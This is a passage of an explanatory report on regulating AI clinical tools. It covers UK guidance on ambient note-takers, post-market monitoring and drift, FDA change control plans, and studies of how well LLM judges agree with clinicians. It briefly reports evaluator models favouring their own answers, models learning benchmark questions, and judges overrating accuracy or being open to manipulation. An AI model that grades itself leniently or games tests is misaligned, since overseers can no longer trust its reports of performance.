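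Treating summaries more strictly than transcripts made some sense. Anyone can check a transcript against the recording word by word, but software that writes a summary also selects what to leave out. If a patient mentions a reaction to penicillin and the summary omits it, the antibiotic tool may later use a record that doesn't list the allergy.

The UK regulator, the MHRA, no longer draws the line there. In its final guidance of 29 July 2026, *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), it says that neither a transcript nor a summary makes a product a device if its only purpose is to document the consultation for a clinician to review. The same applies to draft letters and to clinical codes that match terms spoken in the conversation. A product becomes a device if its maker intends it to suggest diagnoses or treatments, or to order tests without a clinician's approval.

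Marketing can also affect whether a product counts as a device. In one of the agency's examples, a note-taker that only writes summaries is a device because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". In another, a product whose optional "insights" include diagnoses falls under device law despite a disclaimer.

The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* objects that the decision departs from earlier NHS policy. In BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, other doctors and patient advocates say the decision relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have not been trained to assess. Class I devices already had no outside scrutiny before sale, so the decision removes less of it than it might seem. But device law no longer requires the maker of a product that only writes summaries to carry out a clinical evaluation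 or report serious incidents to the MHRA.

### What NHS England asks of note-takers

Hospitals still have work to do when a note-taker is not a device. The two mandatory clinical safety standards apply either way, and NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, which is final but not law, adds recommendations on the text itself. Hospitals should:

- ask the supplier for evidence of accuracy, including clinicians' findings on the rate of errors and omissions;
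- have users review and approve each output before anyone acts on it;
- check performance for different accents, for people who speak English as a second language, and for people with speech disorders;
- audit notes and monitor performance independently of the maker.

NHS England also warns about errors of context, such as recording a patient's "what if" as a confirmed diagnosis. It asks hospitals to define their own accuracy metrics but does not set a maximum error rate or say whether software may do the scoring. Its supplier registry offers limited reassurance, because suppliers certify themselves and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete.

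Most of the protection therefore comes from the clinician's review. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter to NHS leaders, makes users responsible for validating the output before anyone relies on it for care. A doctor who was in the room is well placed to spot a false statement in the note, but omissions are harder to notice, especially at the end of a long clinic.

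### How the approaches compare

In January 2024, the World Health Organization published non-binding guidance on large multimodal models, which are generative models that can take in several kinds of data, such as text and images. It recommends that governments assign a regulator to assess and approve these models for health care. It also recommends independent audits after large-scale release, with published results broken down by characteristics such as age, race and disability. It says developers should design models for well-defined tasks and make them accurate and reliable enough for those tasks, but the guidance is too general to help developers decide how to score a paragraph of generated text.

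The table compares the more specific documents, with the FDA's proposals included for reference.

| | South Korea | AI Airlock pilot | NHS England | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Final guidance | Trial results | Final guidance | Ideas put out for comment |
| Unit tested | Product, plus any foundation model inside it | Early versions of products | Note-taker in its local setting | Finished device as users will see it |
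| Reference standard | A second reader's opinion, if the maker uses RADPEER | Source reports; UK clinical guidelines | None specified | Clinical standard, expert panel or ordinary care |
| Human review | Clinical scoring | Radiologists and other doctors | User approves every output | Independent adjudicators |
| Automated scores | Language-model metrics for analytical performance | Used for repeatability; LLM judge needs independent validation | Not mentioned | LLM judge possible if independent |

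South Korea and AutoMedica take a similar approach, using automated metrics to assess technical performance and clinicians to assess clinical quality. Philips automated more by having a language model score clinical quality, and the MHRA wanted to investigate that use further. The antibiotic tool's maker could reasonably use software to find questions that the tool answers inconsistently, then have infection specialists read those answers. The specialists would also need to read a random sample, because a tool that gives the same wrong dose every time would get a perfect score for repeatability.

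## What must be monitored after release, and what happens when the model changes?

A tool that passes every test before release can become less accurate afterwards, even if nobody changes its code. Its maker may also change it, and if it uses a foundation model, the supplier may change that model without asking the maker. The United States, the European Union and Great Britain all legally require makers to report serious harm, but they differ more on whether makers must also measure how well a product is working.

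### Incident reports and active measurement

Suppose the antibiotic tool recommends a drug that cannot work against a patient's infection, and the patient dies. If the doctor suspects the software and tells the maker, the maker has to investigate and probably has to report the death. But some patients with bloodstream infections die despite good treatment, so the doctor may never suspect the software.

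Incident reports cannot give an error rate. Ten complaints might come from 1,000 uses or from 100,000, and nobody knows how many errors went unreported. To estimate the rate, someone has to check a sample of outputs, including those that nobody complained about.

| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's deadline for reporting a serious incident | 30 days; five working days in some urgent cases | 15 days; ten for a death; two for a serious public health threat | Much the same as in the EU |
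| Plan for actively collecting data on every device | No general duty | Yes | Yes, since June 2025 |
| Standing of these duties | Law | Law | Law |
| Specific advice on monitoring AI performance | Draft guidance | AI Act, from August 2028 | No binding rule |

US law also requires hospitals to report device-related deaths to the FDA and the maker. The quality regulation requires makers to handle complaints and collect feedback, but it doesn't require most of them to measure clinical error rates. The FDA can order studies of certain devices or attach monitoring conditions to an authorisation. Its January 2025 draft guidance encourages makers of AI devices to write a performance monitoring plan. Yoo and Bailey's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* explains that a maker can include such a plan in its application as a way of controlling risk, and that the FDA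 may require one in future.

The EU's MDR requires every maker to collect data on performance and safety throughout a device's life, but largely lets them choose how. For the antibiotic tool, a plan to compare its advice with culture results would be much stronger than one that relied on customer surveys. Great Britain's rules are similar, and they matter particularly for class I software, which has had no outside review.

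### Why performance drifts

Drift is a change in performance over time. According to Yoo and Bailey, the FDA's draft attributes it to changes in patients, in disease patterns and in the systems that supply a device's data, and also mentions cybersecurity threats. Any of these could affect the antibiotic tool:

- The hospital opens a transplant unit, whose patients have unusual infections.
- A resistant strain spreads through the city after the developers have collected their training data.
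- The laboratory installs new software that leaves the kidney result blank when it used to send "pending".
- An attacker alters the records that the tool reads.

Sometimes only the reference standard changes. For example, laboratories occasionally revise the cut-off at which they call a bacterium resistant, which can immediately lower the tool's measured sensitivity.

Inputs are the easiest thing to monitor. If the share of records with no kidney result jumps from 3% to 20%, the hospital can find out the same day. But monitoring inputs doesn't show whether the advice has become worse. Checking that requires correct answers to compare the advice with. Culture results provide these for the resistance warning within days, but clinicians usually have to read free-text replies to judge them.

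### How quickly would a weekly check notice?

Suppose clinicians read a random sample of 200 replies each week and normally find errors in 2% of them, an average of four a week. Because the count varies by chance, an alarm set at five errors would go off in more than a third of ordinary weeks, and staff would soon ignore it. The table shows how three higher thresholds would perform if the error rate suddenly doubled to 4%.

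| Errors needed for an alarm | Average time between false alarms | Chance of catching the doubling in a given week | Average time to catch it |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 20 weeks | 55% | 1.8 weeks |
| 10 | 2.6 years | 28% | 3.6 weeks |
| 12 | 24 years | 11% | 9.3 weeks |

If the alarm is set at ten errors, detection takes nearly four weeks on average, with about a 7% chance of taking more than eight. If doctors ask the tool 50,000 questions a year, they will receive roughly 70 extra wrong replies in the average time before the alarm. The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every error.

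Serious errors are harder to track. If one reply in 1,000 contains a serious error, a weekly sample of 200 replies will contain none in 82% of weeks, and in 67% of weeks after the rate doubles. Adding up results over several weeks helps detect small, lasting increases, and reviewers can read extra replies about high-risk patients. The maker should keep those extra replies out of the random sample, because they would distort the overall rate.

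### Changing a model under an agreed plan

A maker that discovers drift will often want to retrain its model. According to the Congressional Research Service, US device regulation is based on evaluating a product at one point in time, with the expectation that it will stay largely the same, so significant changes generally need a new submission. In 2022 Congress created a statutory exception for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan the FDA has already authorised. The FDA has issued final guidance with recommendations on what to put in the plan.

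The FDA first finalised that guidance in December 2024. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) found it close to the earlier draft, although the FDA had widened the guidance's title from machine learning to AI. The FDA issued the current version in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that it covers all three main routes to authorisation, as well as labelling and quality system duties.

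The FDA recommends three parts. For the version of the antibiotic tool that estimates the chance of success for eight drugs, they might look like this:

1. Description of modifications. Once a year, the maker will retrain the model on new culture results from the same kinds of hospital. The inputs, the eight drugs and the intended use will stay the same.
2. Modification protocol. The maker will test the retrained model on recent infections from hospitals that supplied no training data. It will release the model only if the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity is at least 85% and no major patient group does noticeably worse than before. The protocol also covers how the maker will collect the data, retrain the model, install the update and tell users.
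3. Impact assessment. The maker compares the benefits and risks of the change. A model retrained during an outbreak might become better at recognising the outbreak strain and worse at recognising ordinary infections, so the test set needs enough of both.

If the retrained model fails, the maker cannot release it under the plan. The maker also cannot use the plan to extend the tool to children, because that would change the intended use.

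Testing on new infections each year costs more than reusing the same 500, but it keeps the maker from tuning the model to the test and shows whether the model works on current resistance patterns.

In the EU, a manufacturer must tell its notified body about substantial changes to an approved device, and the notified body may have to assess them. Once the AI Act applies to devices, changes that the manufacturer planned and documented at the first assessment will not count as substantial modifications.

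### When the supplier changes the model

A change control plan works best when the maker knows what it is going to change. But the maker of the version of the antibiotic tool that writes paragraphs may rent its foundation model from another company over the internet. That company might improve the model's reasoning, make it refuse more medical questions or retire the old version. Any of these could change the tool's advice, even if the maker hasn't edited the tool's own code.

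The FDA's 2026 discussion paper only asks for comment on how makers could detect and respond to a supplier's model updates. Covington gives contracts and technical controls as examples. Innolitics advises makers to negotiate advance notice of changes and "version pinning", which keeps a product on one fixed version of the model. Pinning only delays the change if the supplier eventually retires that version, so the maker also needs to know how long it will remain available. Hall Render adds audit rights and contingency planning to these measures.

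Innolitics has also suggested running the same performance test every night to catch changes that the supplier did not announce. This is sensible, but it can miss rare faults. If an update makes the tool give a wrong dose for a type of question that makes up 1 in 1,000, a fixed set of 300 questions has only about a 26% chance of including that type, and repeating the set every night doesn't improve the odds. The maker could add new questions regularly, and should keep them out of the supplier's training data.

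The FDA is considering having makers repeat their pre-sale benchmark tests after a known change and compare the results with the originals. It is less clear who would have to approve the change. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options ranging from a record in the maker's own quality system to FDA authorisation before release. Presumably, a new greeting on the opening screen would need only the internal record, and a new model that chooses doses would need FDA authorisation.

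A predetermined change control plan might cover some supplier updates, but Hall Render doubts that makers can specify them fully in advance. A maker could plan to adopt the supplier's next version if it passes certain tests. That plan would describe the tests but not the change, so the FDA would have to trust the tests to reveal any new fault. The quality regulation has a similar weakness, because it requires makers to verify a released product again only when the design changes. Lenz points out that a generative device may change continuously, or drift with no distinct change, and suggests that the regulation may need an update.

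### Who should do the monitoring?

The FDA asked for advice on monitoring on 30 September 2025, almost a year before the discussion paper. The request covered AI devices in general and created no requirements. The FDA wanted advice on performance measures, sources of data, the use of expert reviewers, the effects of people's interaction with AI, and what should trigger a new assessment. According to Medical Device Network, the FDA was concerned that makers mostly evaluate these devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict how a device behaves in changing conditions.

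MedTech Dive reported that there were more than 100 replies and that respondents disagreed mainly about new duties and who should bear them. Patients wanted stronger reporting and more openness. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, said that people experience a device's mistakes as extra visits, extra tests and confusion about why their care changed. Standard measures rarely capture these burdens. Dan Noyes, a healthcare AI strategist who lives with a chronic condition, wanted makers to tell patients when they update a model.

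The American Hospital Association wanted makers to monitor their products, from periodic revalidation to continuous surveillance depending on the risk. It said that some hospitals, especially rural ones, lack the staff to monitor the products themselves. The American College of Surgeons also wanted vendors to do the monitoring.

Device companies opposed new general requirements. AdvaMed, their largest trade group in the United States, argued that the quality regulation already provides "robust mechanisms" and that duplicate rules could harm safety and innovation. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association said that "locked" models, which do not change on their own after release, may not need monitoring.

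The argument about locked models is weak because a locked model can't adapt when resistance patterns or laboratory systems change, so its performance may drift more than that of a model its maker retrains. AdvaMed's point that no single method suits every device is better, but the quality regulation lets makers rely mainly on complaints, which miss many of the errors that worry patients.

The hospitals' association asked the FDA to concentrate on high-risk devices and, according to 24x7, to exclude decision-support tools that fall outside the legal definition of a device. The FDA has little power over those tools anyway, and no federal device rule requires their makers to monitor them. Monitoring is therefore left to hospitals, including those that say they cannot do it.

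### Less evidence before sale, more afterwards

In the 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks whether it could accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device in return for closer monitoring. MedTech Dive reported that makers would be responsible for the monitoring, though clinicians, hospitals and payers might have a role. The FDA describes three monitoring methods, applied here to the antibiotic tool.

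| Method | What the maker would do | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic re-benchmarking | Repeat the tests from before sale and apply the same pass marks | Questions that doctors ask but the test does not include |
| Clinician review of samples | Have independent specialists read real questions and replies | Rare errors, and facts missing from the record |
| Drift monitoring | Track changes in inputs, replies and measured performance | A fault that was there from the start |

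The agency also asks whether software agents could do some of this work, which would raise the question of who checks the agents.

Yujan Shrestha of Innolitics proposed a similar trade to the FDA's advisory committee in November 2024, according to the FDA's summary of the meeting. Innolitics argues that a study done months before launch measures one version of a model on one group of patients, and can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. Monitoring continues after launch and can find failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics advises companies seeking clearance, so it has an interest in a cheaper route, but its argument about rare errors is sound.

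After release, reviewers who read 200 replies a week would reach 3,000 in 15 weeks. If they found no serious errors, the highest plausible rate of serious errors would be 0.1%, compared with 1% after a pre-sale test of 300 replies that also found none. If the true rate were 1%, they would have an 87% chance of seeing at least one serious error in the first week. Few companies could afford to review 3,000 replies before they had any income.

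Meanwhile, doctors would be using the tool on patients. At 50,000 questions a year, a 1% rate of serious errors means about ten a week, of which the sample would contain only about two. Monitoring can limit how long this goes on, but only if the maker is willing to stop selling a product its income depends on.

### Would the FDA accept its own bargain?

The idea predates generative AI. Lenz notes that the FDA's existing guidance on benefits and risks already allows some questions about effectiveness in premarket approval and De Novo applications to be resolved with data collected after a device goes on sale. In her experience, the agency has been reluctant to allow this in practice, so it would have to change how its reviewers work as well as its guidance.

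The FDA rejected a more radical version in April 2026. Harrison.ai, which makes radiology software, had petitioned for a partial exemption from 510(k) review for four types of device that help detect, diagnose or triage disease in medical images. Under the exemption, a company that already had clearance for one such device could have sold later ones without a new review if it monitored them after sale and met other conditions. The petition arrived on 22 October 2025 and drew more than 45 comments, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review.

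Most commenters opposed the exemption. RSNA, a radiologists' society, objected that it would cover entirely new products, including those with untested designs, as well as small changes to existing ones.

Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the FDA's letter of 1 April gave several reasons for refusing the petition. The agency said that one clearance doesn't show that a company can develop the next device properly. It had reviewed all the devices it cleared under one product code over several years and found that it had put every application on hold, partly because of problems with performance testing or its results. Many of those companies already had clearance for a similar device. The FDA also said the petition gave it no way to evaluate each company's monitoring plan.

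The letter also rejected the claim that radiologists would readily notice a device's mistakes. When software marks a suspicious area on a screening mammogram, the doctor often needs a biopsy to know whether the mark is correct. Users of the antibiotic tool face the same difficulty when a culture grows nothing. This difficulty makes any monitoring system that depends on users' complaints unreliable.

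The refusal of Harrison.ai's petition doesn't rule out the trade-off in the discussion paper. Harrison.ai wanted some products to skip review, whereas the FDA is considering a review that tolerates more uncertainty. An FDA reviewer could examine the monitoring plan before sale, which would answer one objection to the petition. But the record of applications on hold is a strong argument for keeping substantial testing in that review, because those companies had a chance to correct their evidence before patients depended on the device.

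The FDA may also lack the power to enforce the bargain, as Lenz suggests. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress gave the FDA 90 days from the passage of its 2026 budget to identify any legal changes it needs to oversee AI devices after release. If the agency has no clear power to act when a maker neglects monitoring, it would be giving up evidence in return for a promise to monitor that it might not be able to enforce. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well, but that in her experience "that's not always happening".

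### Loosening oversight in stages

A regulator could also loosen supervision in stages as evidence accumulates. For example, if an AI system prescribed acne creams without a doctor's visit, a physician could approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after they were made for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

Supervision is closest at first, when people know least about the system. If the physicians find no serious mistakes in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of serious mistakes could still plausibly be as high as about 3%. If they find none in the first 500, that limit falls to about 0.6%. Those rates may be acceptable for acne creams, where most mistakes do limited harm, but they would not be for a tool that placed its own antibiotic orders for bloodstream infections, because a patient could die before a doctor reviewed the decision.

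These stages depend only on the number of patients. A regulator that adopted them for riskier products would also want a pass mark at each stage and a rule for returning to an earlier one. If the supplier replaced the underlying model after patient 500, most of the evidence would be about the old system, and a physician might need to approve every prescription again.

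## How well does automated evaluation of clinical text agree with clinicians?

Many developers use software to score generated text to save clinicians' time. Neither US nor EU device law sets a minimum level of agreement between such software and clinicians. The FDA has only asked for comment on the idea of using a language model as an adjudicator. The evidence on how well automated scoring works comes from research.

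In *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025), Garcia, Sidulova and Badano expand on the three approaches that Badano outlined to the FDA's advisory committee in 2024. They wrote the paper as FDA scientists, but it is a research article and creates no requirements.

| | Benchmarks | Human experts | Model-based evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Fixed test sets with metrics chosen in advance | Experts set the reference standard and assess the output | A separate model assesses the output, with human oversight |
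| Strengths | Practical; compares many models on the same data | Clinically relevant; adapts to new tasks; can reveal unexpected risks | Cheap; works at large scale; could monitor a tool in real time |
| Weaknesses | Narrow tasks; misses real-world complexity; models may have seen the questions | Expensive, subjective and variable | Hard to validate; open to manipulation; can itself hallucinate |

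One cited example of models that have learned a test comes from programming, where the performance of 51 models fell by an average of 39.4% when researchers made subtle changes to a set of problems.

Garcia and colleagues say developers should show that a model-based evaluator reproduces human assessments before they rely on it, and then recheck it periodically, because its errors carry over into the results for the device. Suppose a tool makes errors in 4% of its replies and the evaluator misses half of them. The developer will measure an error rate of 2%. If the evaluator later starts to miss three-quarters of the errors, the measured rate will fall to 1%, even though the tool has not improved. For safety-critical uses, Garcia and colleagues think current evidence supports adding model-based evaluation to human review, but not replacing human review.

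### Scoring one discharge summary

To see how the main methods work, suppose a doctor writes this discharge summary: "Treated for a bloodstream infection with gentamicin. Severe penicillin allergy. Take ciprofloxacin for seven days. Repeat kidney test in one week."

A language model summarises the same record: "Treated for a bloodstream infection with gentamicin. Take ciprofloxacin for seventeen days. Repeat kidney test in one week." The summary gives the wrong length of treatment and leaves out the allergy, so the next doctor might prescribe penicillin.

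Word-overlap scores such as ROUGE count the words or phrases that two texts share. The model's summary has 18 words, the doctor's has 21, and they share 17. A simple version of the score doubles the number of shared words and divides by the total number of words in both summaries, which gives 34 ÷ 39, or 87%. A safe summary in different words scores only 42%: "Bacteria in the blood cleared on gentamicin. Never give penicillin: previous anaphylaxis. Continue ciprofloxacin for a week. Check creatinine after seven days."

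Embedding scores such as BERTScore are designed to compare meaning. A language model turns each word, in its context, into a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. The software pairs each word with its closest match in the other text and averages the similarities. The safe summary would do better on this score, because "anaphylaxis" is close to "allergy". But "seven" is also close to "seventeen", and the average gives an allergy no more weight than a kidney test.

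An LLM judge evaluates text using a rubric, a set of written criteria. Developers give the model the summary, usually with the source record, and ask it to rate accuracy from 1 to 5, answer yes or no, or choose the better of two summaries. The wording matters because "Does the summary list every drug allergy?" is more likely to expose a missing allergy than "Is the summary complete?"

Some developers use a panel of models and take the majority vote or the average. If three models each miss 10% of errors, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will miss only 2.8%. If they all miss the same errors, the panel will still miss 10%.

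Software can also check each claim separately. VeriFact, a system built at Stanford, splits a text into short statements and searches the patient's record for facts relevant to each one. A language model then labels each statement "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed". VeriFact should catch "ciprofloxacin for seventeen days", because the record lists seven days. It will not detect the missing allergy, because the summary has no statement about allergies for it to check.

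*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) describes the reverse method, which starts with a list of key facts and checks whether the summary contains each one. A panel of ten models agreed with the majority judgment of seven physicians more closely than a single physician did. This method would find the missing allergy only if the allergy was on the list.

| Method | Seventeen days instead of seven | Missing allergy |
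|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Costs one word | Costs three words |
| Embedding score | Probably costs little | Probably costs little |
| LLM judge with a rubric | Can catch it if given the prescription | Can catch it if given the record and asked about omissions |
| Panel of LLM judges | As above, with fewer one-off slips | As above, unless the models share a blind spot |
| Claim-by-claim check | Should catch it | Misses it |
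| Key-fact check | Catches it only if the length of treatment is on the list | Catches it only if the allergy is on the list |

### What do the agreement figures mean?

Percentage agreement is the share of cases in which the evaluator and the clinicians give the same answer. It can be very misleading when errors are rare. If clinicians found serious errors in 20 of 1,000 hypothetical replies, an evaluator that flagged no errors would still agree with them on 98% of the replies.

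| | Clinicians find a serious error | Clinicians find none | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Evaluator flags the reply | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Evaluator does not flag it | 15 | 975 | 990 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The evaluator agrees with the clinicians on 980 replies, or 98%, but misses 15 of the 20 serious errors. Software that never flagged anything would also reach 98%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. Here the clinicians flag 2% of replies and the evaluator flags 1%. If they did so at random, they would both flag 0.02% and both pass 97.02%, so they would agree 97.04% of the time. Kappa is the improvement over chance, divided by the largest improvement possible:

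κ = (0.98 − 0.9704) ÷ (1 − 0.9704) ≈ 0.32

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The kappa of 0.32 is therefore a warning sign, despite the 98% agreement. Software that flagged nothing would have a kappa of 0. Some researchers instead use Gwet's AC1, a different correction for chance that stays high when one answer is very common. AC1 would be about 0.98 for both this evaluator and software that flagged nothing. Assessing safety also requires the sensitivity, which is 25%.

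Researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC) to measure agreement between numerical scores. It is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the texts rather than between the raters. Some versions ignore a constant gap between raters. If clinicians score three summaries 1, 2 and 3 and the evaluator scores them 3, 4 and 5, these versions show perfect agreement. The evaluator has ranked the summaries correctly, but its higher scores would let a bad one meet a fixed pass mark.

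### Tests with newer models

Szymanski and colleagues found that LLM judges choosing the better of two answers agreed with dietitians 68% of the time and with clinical psychologists 64% of the time (*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs in Expert Knowledge Tasks*, 2024). Those models are now old, but tests published in 2026 still show large gaps.

Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, compared six LLM judges with experts on texts from a German university hospital. They chose open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own computers, because European data protection law restricts sending patients' records to outside companies. For each task, they took a judge that agreed well with the experts and worked out what would have changed if that judge had replaced them.

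| Task | Texts | Effect of replacing the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Rate one text | Summaries of clinical reports and nursing notes | 57.2% of ratings changed (48.5% to 64.8%) |
| Choose between two texts | Discharge summaries | 41.7% of winners changed (26.9% to 58.4%) |
| Find errors | Letters to cancer patients | The judge missed 10% of major or critical errors (5% to 18%) |

The 10% figure is probably optimistic, because the researchers chose that judge based on its results on the same letters. Across all models and instructions, the judges found between 13% and 90% of the harmful errors. The judge that found 90% had the lowest chance-corrected agreement because it also raised many false alarms. A hospital that chose its evaluator by agreement alone would therefore have rejected the judge that missed the fewest harmful errors.

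Clinicians also often differ by a point, so the 57.2% is less bad than it sounds. Pakull and colleagues therefore compared how far each judge's ratings and the human raters' ratings were from the experts' median. Every judge did worse overall than the humans on the report summaries, but most did about as well on the nursing summaries. The judge chosen for the report summaries overrated their accuracy far more often than it underrated it, so a developer relying on that judge would think the summaries were more accurate than they were.

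The German study left out the strongest commercial models. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three from mid-2026: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. In the study, 149 US physicians compared pairs of answers from these models and OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool. Most of the questions were real ones from doctors. The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs.

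The models generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, but they ranked the others differently. Feng and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The average was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which rated its own answers highly although the physicians had ranked them last. A panel of models scored −0.07, below Gemini and Claude.

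These numbers make the disagreement look somewhat larger than it is. With only four systems to rank, swapping two adjacent ones lowers tau by a third, and the physicians rated Gemini and Claude almost equally on accuracy. The physicians' ranking is also open to question. OpenEvidence ran the survey, most of the questions came from its own users, and only 1.2% of the doctors it emailed completed the evaluation. Physicians also tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, and GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83% of comparisons.

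*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, reported a median agreement with experts of 83%, a median kappa of 0.78 and a median correlation of 0.69. Each median comes from only 10 to 13 studies, and a study's result can depend heavily on how agreement is measured. In one study, agreement was 80% but kappa was 0.59. In another, the LLM judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

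*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 studies and found that 13 involved no human experts. Agreement was 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation but 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning.

Other recent results fit this pattern. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), GPT-5.1 did narrow tasks such as extracting the final diagnosis from a text, and a clinician who checked its output found precision of at least 0.95 and recall of at least 0.96. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports 93.1% agreement with physicians, and a kappa of 0.852, when an LLM judge sorted answers to patients' questions about surgery into four defined categories. For the antibiotic tool, software could probably be trusted to extract the name of the recommended drug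 from each reply, but judging whether the drug was a sensible choice is much harder.

### Does the software match clinicians?

Several well-known studies report that an automated evaluator agrees with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with one another.

| Test | Evaluator | Measure | Evaluator and clinicians | Clinicians with one another |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| HealthBench | Gemma-4-31B | Macro F1 | 0.698 | 0.672 |
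| MedHELM | Panel of three models | ICC | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| VeriFact, whole sentences | Llama 3.1 70B | Agreement | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| VeriFact, single claims | Llama 3.1 70B | Agreement | 88.8% | 88.5% |

HealthBench is OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote the scoring criteria, and a language model decides whether each reply meets them. To check the original grader, GPT-4.1, OpenAI collected 60,896 judgements from physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709 and agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

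Macro F1 gives equal weight to "met" and "not met", even if one is much rarer. This is sensible because the physicians answered "met" 77% of the time. A grader that always output "met" would agree with them that often, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.44.

The Gemma result in the table comes from *MeditronFO* (2026), which also shows that two acceptable graders can give different scores. On one part of HealthBench, the new grader scored the same model 6.4 points lower than OpenAI had. On the full benchmark it scored the model higher, so a fixed correction would not make the scores match. If the antibiotic tool had to score 80% to pass, whether it passed could depend on the grader. The comparison with physicians also depends on the sample. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 in a check on 52 of the English cases, below the physicians' 0.728.

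*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of 35 medical benchmarks and uses a panel of three language models to score free text. It concludes that the panel reflects clinicians' judgement better than older automated scores do. The evidence is weak, because the study compared the panel with clinicians on only 56 texts. The panel's intraclass correlation (ICC) with clinicians was 0.47, with a confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.69, while BERTScore, an older score, got 0.44. On the 31 clinical notes, the panel got 0.31 and simple word overlap got 0.45. The study also adjusted for each rater's average and spread, so it could not detect a panel that scored every text too generously.

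In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford and colleagues tested LLM judges on summaries of patients' records, using 160 summaries for development and 40 for the final test. The judges scored the summaries with the PDSQI-9, which rates nine qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. The best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.818 with clinicians, according to a review, *Artificial Authority*. It took 22 seconds per summary, while physicians took about ten minutes.

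This is a strong result, but Pakull and colleagues object that a pooled figure can hide failure on a single criterion. Their own judges had fairly high overall reliability when rating German summaries, even though they rated accuracy too highly.

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) had the most detailed human reference. Three clinicians labelled each of 13,290 statements from the hospital records of 100 patients, which took 1,618 hours in total. The researchers compare VeriFact's best result, 92.7% on whole sentences, with the clinicians' best, 88.5% on single claims. When both are measured on single claims, VeriFact's advantage almost disappears.

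Even that comparison favours the software. The study compared VeriFact's answers with the clinicians' majority verdict, which removes many individual slips, but compared each clinician with other individuals. The overall percentages also come mostly from true statements, which are easy to confirm. Clinicians agreed only 34% of the time on claims in AI-written summaries that at least one of them had marked "not supported", although this figure is low partly because the group includes every dispute over whether a claim was "not supported". VeriFact did worse on doctor-written summaries, partly because doctors know things that are not in the record.

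### Missing information is harder to judge

In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM judges could tell complete answers to patients' questions from incomplete ones. Across three models, including GPT-5 Mini, and several rubrics, the AUROC ranged from 0.49, no better than chance, to 0.66. Even with the judges' help, clinicians would have had to read at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

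The judges also often reached the same verdict as clinicians for different reasons. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched in only 24.6% of cases. In one example about pregnancy, which would count as a success in a simple agreement figure, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge wanted a warning about pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure.

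The HealthBench dataset is weaker than it looks because GPT-4.1 produced the "clinician" verdicts by applying the physicians' criteria. In the other dataset, clinicians marked the omissions themselves, and the judges did even worse, with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.56. DeLucia and colleagues did not test the largest commercial models, which might do better.

*Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a study of answers about eye disease, found a similar but milder weakness. The automated judge agreed with a senior ophthalmologist more closely than a junior colleague did on accuracy (kappa 0.788 versus 0.664), but less closely on completeness (0.436 versus 0.572).

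An LLM judge would be more likely to find omissions in the antibiotic tool's replies if it had a fixed list of questions about allergies, kidney function and drug interactions. But the list would cover only the omissions someone had anticipated.

### Style, order and shared errors

Automated evaluators often reward features that have little to do with clinical quality, such as a text's position in a comparison. Pakull and colleagues showed each automated judge pairs of discharge summaries, one written by a doctor and one by a model, in both orders. Swapping the order reversed 17% to 34% of the verdicts, depending on the judge. Developers can detect this by running every comparison in both orders, but they still have to decide how to handle contradictory verdicts.

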